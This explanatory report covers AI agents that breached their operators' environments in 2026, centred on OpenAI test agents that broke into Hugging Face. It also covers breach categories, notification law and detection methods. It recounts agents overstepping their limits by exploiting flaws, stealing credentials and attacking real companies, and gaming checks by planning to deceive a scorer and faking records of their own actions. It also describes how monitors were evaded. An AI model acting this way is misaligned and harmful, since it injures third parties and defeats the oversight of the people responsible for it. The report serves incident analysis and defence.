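# When AI systems breach their environments: detection, containment and the duty to tell others

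## What counts as a breach, and who owes what to whom

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or an email account, to pursue a task over many steps with little human help. During 2026, some agents went beyond the computers and permissions their operators had given them and entered other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, in July, agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes Claude, then searched its own test records and found that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. By late September, models from Google DeepMind and Meta had also caused breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

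A company in this position has to notice the breach and stop it. It then has to tell the organisations whose systems its agent reached (notification), tell the public authorities concerned (reporting), and publish an account for everyone else (public disclosure), roughly in that order. People often use these three terms interchangeably, but each task has its own audience and rules, and a company can do one well while neglecting another.

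### Why agents have tools and a network at all

Developers connect agents to other systems because much of the work they want from them is impossible otherwise, though allowing no connections would be the simplest way to prevent a breach. In training, a model practises tasks that call for files, software packages and sometimes web pages. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a research environment that gave agents a command line, a browser and the means to install packages, with tighter or looser network rules depending on the work. According to the report, in May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, a spreadsheet exercise that depended on linked online files in a setting with no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to reach the files and tried, without success, to do so through the server that supplied its software packages.

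Before releasing a model, developers want to know the most an attacker could do with it. A common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers usually run such tests without the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product, because the filters would hide the ability being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also gave its agents open internet access, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it too. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

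In everyday use, whether inside a company or in a service sold to the public, an AI agent works on live systems from the start. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* lists coding assistants that can change a firm's software, agents that can alter user accounts, and agents with access to email, calendars and finance systems. Such agents may not be isolated from the systems around them, and the permissions on their accounts set the limit on what they may do.

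In training and testing, the usual barrier is a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from both the developer's internal systems and the public internet. OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated compartment of a machine, and controlled the network boundary separately. Agents got software from an internal copy of the public package collections, and some could read web pages through a controlled cache. A working sandbox therefore often has deliberate openings. It may also block access to internal systems but not to the internet. AISI's sandbox kept agents away from the institute's other systems but left the internet open, so AISI could correctly say that nothing had escaped from it, even though its agents had acted against real people and organisations.

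### Four kinds of breach

For that reason "sandbox escape" is too narrow a term. An agent's environment consists of the computers, networks, accounts and permissions within which its operator means it to act. A breach occurs when an AI system acts outside that environment or those permissions, whether it defeats a barrier or uses a route that someone left open. The cases of 2026 fall into four kinds:

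- A barrier defeated. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in software inside the test network to reach the internet, and from there Hugging Face.
- A route left open by misconfiguration. Claude models had internet access during tests whose instructions stated that they had none.
- Permitted internet access used beyond its scope. An agent that AISI had deliberately put online tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.
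- A breach from an outside evaluator's infrastructure. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, recount.

These categories overlap because the first three concern how the agent got out and the last concerns whose computers it was working from. The misconfigured Claude tests fall under two. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they took place in the environment of Irregular, a company that runs security tests for Anthropic, after a misunderstanding between the two companies about internet access. AISI was also an outside evaluator, of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Location still needs its own category because it determines who can stop the run and who holds which records.

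How much the route should matter is open to dispute. Anthropic says that Claude used an open path, whereas OpenAI's models broke through a closed one. It therefore regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its makers intend. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, and it grants that the line is not sharp. In one of the three incidents, the model recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security firm, draws the same distinction but concludes that in both cases instructions cannot make up for weaknesses in the underlying infrastructure. The route affects what the developer must repair and how far it was at fault, but it changes very little for the affected organisation, whose credentials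 are in the wrong hands either way.

A breach can be minor. In September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its sandbox and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. A breach can also fall short of "loss of control", a phrase now common in the press. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI uses it to mean a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. AISI's case hardly fits that definition, because it shut down its runs within about an hour of the alarm, but its agents had by then been acting outside their task for up to three days.

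A near miss, at the lower end of the scale, is a breach or attempted breach that caused no legally recognised harm. The same newspaper describes one that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

### The case nobody has yet reported

Another kind of breach is a model copying itself to machines that its developer does not control. There was no public record of this happening outside experiments by the end of November 2026. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the company's three July cases.

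On 12 October Anthropic published a study of whether models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. To spread, a model must find a device, gain the right to run code on it, transfer its own files, start up there and repeat the sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) managed the separate steps but struggled to complete the chain. GLM-5.2 completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. The devices in that test were emulations that required no authentication, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study. The article adds that Anthropic concedes it has not publicly shown a model spreading among real consumer devices in normal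 operation. Anthropic's projection that small models could do this by the end of 2026 extends a past trend.

The case matters because most of the duties above would become hard to carry out. A developer can now end a breach by ending the run. Copies on other people's machines could not be shut down centrally, and nobody would have a list of the organisations and households whose devices were affected and who needed to be told.

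### The parties

The developer trains the model and usually runs it during training and testing. An outside evaluator is another organisation that tests the model, often on the evaluator's own infrastructure. An affected third party is any organisation or person outside the developer whose systems, accounts or data the AI system reached.

The affected parties often outnumber the targets. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude had not targeted this company, but it took the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In AISI's case, the affected parties included individuals, such as the volunteer maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive using invented identities.

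PyPI belongs to another group, the infrastructure hosts, whose platforms an agent passes through or leaves material on. Hosts can do things the developer cannot. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. GitHub, the code-sharing platform involved in AISI's case, helped the institute remove what the agent had left and contact the users the agent had approached.

The authorities include the police, data protection regulators and the European Union's AI Office. The public is owed an account partly for a practical reason, since it includes other developers who may act on it. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later.

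Some breaches do not fit these roles well. WorkOS, which supplies software to other developers, found in October that someone had been taking customer records from an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher then came forward and said the intruder was an agent from the researcher's own tests that had left its sandbox. The person running the agent was neither a model's developer nor an evaluator working for one. In such cases, the duties to notice the breach, stop it and tell others can only begin with whoever ran the agent.

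### The five dates

Five dates make it possible to compare one breach with another:

- Intrusion: when the agent entered the outside system, often a span of days.
- Detection: when someone noticed. The operator and the entered organisation each have a detection date, and one of them may have none.
- Attribution: when someone established which AI system had carried out the intrusion, and who was running it.
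- Notification: when the affected third party heard from the party responsible.
- Public disclosure: when an account appeared for everyone.

A company's response is usually judged by the lag between two of these dates. The earliest intrusion in Anthropic's July account dates from April. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July, sent its notifications on 27 July and disclosed on 30 July. Notification therefore came three days after detection and disclosure six days after, but both came about three months after the earliest intrusion. The longer lag is the relevant one for an organisation whose passwords were exposed in the meantime.

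For Anthropic, detecting a breach also meant identifying its cause, because the evidence was in transcripts of its own model. An organisation breached by someone else's agent does not have those transcripts. WorkOS detected its intrusion on 30 October and disclosed it on 2 November, but could name an AI agent as the cause only on 6 November, after the researcher had come forward. Even when someone comes forward, attribution can remain incomplete. When agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in October, a firm called Trajectory Labs said the agents were its own and ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch could not independently confirm the model, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of the published accounts.

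Reports to authorities have no fixed place in this sequence, because each law sets its own deadline and different parties may have to file at different times.

### How this differs from an ordinary data breach

Data breach law developed to deal with intruders who hide their actions, so the duty to report falls on the organisation they entered, the only party within the law's reach that has any evidence. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains how this works under the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The organisation responsible for the personal data must tell the regulator without undue delay, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, and may supply missing details later. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires the organisations it covers to give an early warning of significant incidents within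 24 hours. These duties are the same when the intruder is an AI system. The organisation that was entered "remains the regulated party", in the law firm's words, and must still answer for its own security.

In the breaches of 2026, the intruder's operator was usually a known company with a legal department and a record of what its agent had done. But the law applies the reporting deadline to the victim, who may not know about the breach. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July account by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A duty that begins when the victim becomes aware of a breach would not have begun for them until Anthropic contacted them.

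Hugging Face did notice the intrusion, but it disclosed it and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* explains that whether to involve the police, what to tell clients and how insurance applies all depend on whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test, and that a victim may have to act before it can find out.

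Developers can miss breaches that appear in their own records. Zack Korman, who heads an AI security firm, remarked to ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs" and still failed to catch what its agents were doing. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A duty to tell others about breaches therefore achieves little unless developers must also look for them. The developer's records show what the agent did, but the organisation whose systems it entered is better placed to judge what the data meant and whom its loss could hurt. A sound assessment needs both, which is an argument for early contact even when the developer's own inquiry is unfinished.

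Other branches of law do not clearly fill the gap. Fischer and Presta observe that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, so data protection law has little application. The main US statute on computer crime requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* notes that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Mondaq considers negligence a better fit, since OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards in an environment that failed to contain the model. But a victim can bring a negligence claim only after the harm, and has to know whom to sue. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the July incident as evidence that better information-sharing requirements were needed. At the end of November, no US federal law clearly required a developer to report such a breach. The closest state and EU rules cover "critical safety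 incidents" and "serious incidents", both narrower legal categories than a breach. Much of what the table below assigns to developers is therefore voluntary.

| Task | Who performs it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the breach | Developer or outside evaluator, from logs and transcripts; the entered organisation, from its own monitoring | The evidence sits in the logs for months and nobody reads it |
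| Stop it | Whoever runs the agent; hosts remove what it left behind | Someone sees the alert and the run continues |
| Tell affected third parties | Developer or outside evaluator, with help from hosts in reaching their users | The message comes weeks late, or goes to a general inbox |
| Report to authorities | Developer, under AI law; the entered organisation, under data protection and cybersecurity law | Each party decides that the event fits no legal definition, and nobody files |
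| Publish an account | Developer or outside evaluator, with independent reviewers who can see the records | The company speaks only when a newspaper asks, or outsiders have no means of checking what it published |

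## A worked case: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented breach of 2026, because three groups with different evidence wrote about it. Hugging Face had the traces the agents left on its servers. OpenAI had the agents' own records and its internal security alerts. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, read the agents' reasoning for the days around the attack. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on several dates, including the date the breach began. All times are in UTC.

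### Warning signs before the attack

OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, but the timeline at the end of its technical report goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a stray file to Artifactory, the server that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages. On 12 May an agent in training lacked a file it needed for its task and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that OpenAI had neither planned nor authorised. The agents did not have to hack the server, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

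On 26 May agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. The same day other agents, which had permission to read web pages, found six Hugging Face access tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords) that had leaked online. They used tokens from this set to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. It was still a breach, because agents used strangers' accounts on an outside platform, and it came 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face's own servers.

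People at OpenAI saw parts of this at the time. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

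By late on 4 July, the agents' traffic had overloaded the server and it went down. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, found the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The technical report lists the rebuilt server as online at 01:16 on 6 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also give 6 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood account. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists the rebuilt server under 8 July, probably because it was already online by then.

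OpenAI says it restarted the tests because the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. One team had seen the board in May and responders had described it on 27 June, but this information had not reached the people who decided whether the tests could continue. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

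### The attack

In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give a way in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July.

After the restart, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had again reached a public website. Later that day they built a new message board on the rebuilt server. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, with its safeguards reduced for the test.

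The agents combined leaked user credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get from one server to administrator access. They extracted the first internal data at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of one machine, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

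Much of the attack then stopped without anyone at OpenAI intervening. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that the METR and Redwood researchers could identify. The researchers do not know why so many ended together. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face and OpenAI date the start of the intrusion differently. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* by the Italian technology firm noze, runs from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July because it includes the agents' escape and their preparations on other companies' machines. Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands on an outside cloud application from 04:01 on 9 July, whereas OpenAI's first entry for this is 08:30. 11 July is the better start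 date for the compromise of Hugging Face's own systems, although the agents had left OpenAI's environment by 8 July.

### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face found the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected it "earlier this week", which must mean 13 July or very close to it, since that is when the agents lost access. The disclosure credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and in particular its linking of several signals. The later timeline is less flattering. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's defences produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were linked only at the end. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within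 minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it lost time over the weekend.

Within three days of shutting the agents out, Hugging Face had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials it knew of. It had also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public. It advised all users to replace their access tokens. It could not yet say which model the agents ran on, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), dated 20 July, still described an unnamed attacker.

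Hugging Face used AI to work out what had happened. It first sent its attack logs to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, and says that this took hours where such work usually takes days. The depth of the analysis mattered for the clean-up because the agents had encoded their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. If Hugging Face had relied on that search, the other three quarters would have remained in use.

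Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's own summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions. The daily figures that noze gives show how uneven they were:

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment, setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
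| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, attempts to stay, clean-up |

Much of the activity on 9 July took place outside Hugging Face, so the total is not a count of attacks on the company. It also includes only what the company could recover.

Hugging Face confirmed that agents had accessed five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. It found that they had read an internal database but not changed it, and that public models and published software were intact. noze concludes that customer and partner data were not affected, but OpenAI reports that agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. noze's conclusion holds only if a user's private test data does not count as customer data. Hugging Face's review also found no unauthorised changes to its source code, while OpenAI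 describes an agent altering a private repository and proposing the change for inclusion. The proposal was closed and the altered copy deleted, so the change never entered the product and there may have been nothing left for the review to find.

Hugging Face also inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. The agents' transcripts later pointed to a different motive.

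### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the published intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, which were still running and had turned back to OpenAI's internal network.

The alert that OpenAI acted on came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned that internal activity. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a store of internal credentials, including some belonging to the monitoring tool, and took control of the machine that Artifactory ran on.

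During the clean-up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its systems. It added that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI concluded from this that its agents were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face the same day.

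The source of the intrusion was identified through a routine warning about leaked passwords, sent before OpenAI understood what had happened. Hugging Face's logs already contained part of the answer, though it is not clear since when.

In its public statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The sentence directly follows a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, which suggests that OpenAI had caught that attack. The later report shows that OpenAI had caught an attack on itself, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. The statement does credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own systems.

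Stopping the agents took longer than the statement implied. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and believed by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the research model and closely related models. It found one more version still in use on 29 July. It also paused some of its training.

OpenAI says it has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it had improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so they ought to catch this attack.

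### The other accounts and services

In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said that during the incident its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. The models used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two. OpenAI had also found "a few accounts" that models had entered during other evaluations, but it gave no details.

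The technical report describes two cases at length. From 9 to 13 July, agents used a login they had found in a public archive to access an account on a file-storage service, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. They used the account to store credentials, files for the attack and data from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service beyond the use of that one account. In the other case, a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running an application that anyone could use without logging in. Agents took it over and launched much of the attack on Hugging Face from it. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the incident on his blog, quotes Modal's chief technology officer telling Reuters that the customer had left the application open and that Modal's own platform was never compromised.

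OpenAI accepts Modal's description, which seems to be correct. However, the description covers only the platform, and the agents had full control of the customer's application. In its update, OpenAI similarly promises to notify "service owners" but doesn't mention the people whose accounts the agents used. The public list may also be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues left out some of the search terms OpenAI had used to find relevant transcripts, because those terms named services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident.

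### From the first statement to the full reports

OpenAI issued its first statement a day after attribution and labelled its findings preliminary. The statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", but did not mention the signs from May and June or the security incident of 5 July. "Pre-release" suggested a coming product, which OpenAI corrected a week later by explaining that the model was a research prototype. Some readers disliked the tone, which mixed an admission with claims about the models' capabilities. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

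OpenAI soon faced pressure to disclose more. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

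Hugging Face published its timeline a month before OpenAI published its own. noze dates the Hugging Face timeline to 27 July. Willison (2026), writing on 28 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, described it as just released, and Fortune later gave the date as 29 July. Fortune's date cannot be right, because OpenAI's update of 28 July already refers to the timeline, and 27 July fits all the other evidence.

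OpenAI presented some of its findings at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August, the same day as the METR and Redwood investigation. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to publish in such detail or to give outside researchers access.

### What the outside researchers examined

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

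The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts found by a much simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board. Allowing for overlap, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete this collection was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

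About 1,200 agents used the board during the period, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents active on the board on 11 July, as the attack accelerated. They report that more than 90% of these quickly joined, though the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their task.

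The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents broke in. Within hours of setting up the board, agents could generate the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They assumed, from a published paper about the test, that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs, which showed agents opening files of solutions.

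The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but practically all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the researchers saw only one from before the server was rebuilt on 6 July. The rebuild cleared the earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the researchers saw no board activity from 26 June to 6 July and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical happened in that period.

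OpenAI and the researchers also agreed to leave out several subjects: the events in training in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own network after 13 July, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The researchers did not assess whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. Their work is therefore good evidence about the agents' actions but poor evidence about the company's. The public still depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings and of the days between the intrusion and its attribution.

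Even within the window, they could not settle everything. They had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Their copy of the message board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to delete or edit entries. The investigators found no sign of tampering but could not rule it out. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions, in what looked like small trials. There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that they noticed only late, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

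OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. The authors state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected their judgement in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

### What OpenAI's report left out

In the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report is almost entirely prose, with a table of events. Forlini notes that it omits the prompt OpenAI gave its agents, any code, and the examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat.

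The missing prompt is the most serious of these, because without it outsiders cannot judge how far the instructions encouraged the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues do not reproduce the prompt, but they report that it restricted agents to the specified flaw and included a warning that any other approach would fail, which makes it harder to blame the wording. The complaint about messages is weaker, because OpenAI's report quotes the 12 May request for a missing file, and its summary, published the same day as the report, includes several messages and passages of reasoning from July.

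### The lags

The table counts days from each side's starting date, 11 July for OpenAI and 9 July for Hugging Face.

| Event | Date | Days from 11 July | Days from 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 13 July | 2 | 4 |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 5 | 7 |
| OpenAI receives the alert it acts on | 19 July | 8 | 10 |
| OpenAI attributes the intrusion to its agents and notifies Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 | 11 |
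| OpenAI makes its public statement | 21 July | 10 | 12 |
| Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline | 27 July | 16 | 18 |
| OpenAI publishes its full report, METR and Redwood theirs | 26 August | 46 | 48 |

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it told others quickly. It notified Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, and the full report followed 37 days after attribution. Nearly all the avoidable delay came before attribution. Fourteen days before agents entered Hugging Face, the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue, and responders found the compromised server six days before the entry. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came nearly eight weeks after the internal team's observation in late May.

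## Noticing that a system has left its bounds

OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI's agents acted outside their task for up to three days before anyone at the institute noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to find a breach that dated from January. All three organisations had records of what the agents were doing, but the time each took to notice depended on which records it watched and when somebody read them.

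There are six main ways to find out that an agent has left its bounds, and only some work while it is still running.

| Means | What it can pick up | What it misses | In time to stop a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Connections to unexpected places, unusual transfers of data | Traffic that passes through a permitted service or resembles normal use | Yes, if a rule blocks the connection or someone answers the alert quickly |
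| Alerts on credentials | Accounts behaving oddly, new administrators, use of decoy passwords | Stolen credentials for other organisations' systems | Sometimes, though the agent already has some access |
| Review of stored logs | Breaches that nobody suspected at the time | Anything outside the search, or never recorded | No |
| Monitoring of action sequences | Steps that together amount to something forbidden | Steps that look like the assigned task | Yes, if the check comes before each action |
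| Monitoring of written reasoning | Stated intentions, doubts about whether a target is real | Intentions the model does not write down, false beliefs it states with confidence | Yes, if the monitor runs alongside the agent |
| Complaints from outside | Effects on other people's systems | Breaches the victim has not noticed | Rarely |

### Network traffic and accounts

AISI discovered its breach on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the agent had used Tor only to get round restrictions on GitHub. Its ordinary connections would probably not have stood out, because the institute had given it internet access. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed to watch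 the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

Network monitoring is more useful in a sealed environment, where any outside connection is suspicious and a rule can block it. On 9 July, outbound controls at OpenAI blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package server, which it had permission to use. In a network log, a request relayed this way can look like the server's own traffic.

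The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop its tests on 19 July concerned unusual requests from accounts connected with the package server. Such alerts depend on knowing what each account normally does, which is difficult when many users share one. OpenAI's agents shared a login, so the login alone could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July. The company is also adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires". A typical decoy is a password left where an intruder might find it. No legitimate process would use it, so it should cause few false alarms.

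A developer's account alerts cover only its own accounts. The Hugging Face tokens that agents found online belonged to other people, and only Hugging Face could see them being used.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

After the alert, AISI reviewed the whole test, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. It had run seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none.

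Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this does not estimate how often agents do such things in ordinary use, because the developers' customers do not normally use the models under the same combination of conditions. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' classifiers, the safety filters used in the public product. The task was to break into systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by leaving the intended scope, although agents went out of scope in some correctly configured runs too.

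The runs were also not independent. One agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. A different test of the same models could therefore have produced a much higher or lower count.

Anthropic's first search of its own tests found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The test conditions probably explain much of the gap between this and AISI's 8%. Neither figure applies to released products. The rate per task in ordinary use is probably lower than AISI's, but agents perform far more ordinary tasks than tests, so even a very low rate could produce many breaches.

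### Anthropic's search of its stored logs

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have done so, then stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises whose instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

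In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic described this as the most serious impact it had found. In its September assessment, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

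In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Early in the run, the model wrote that this would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026.

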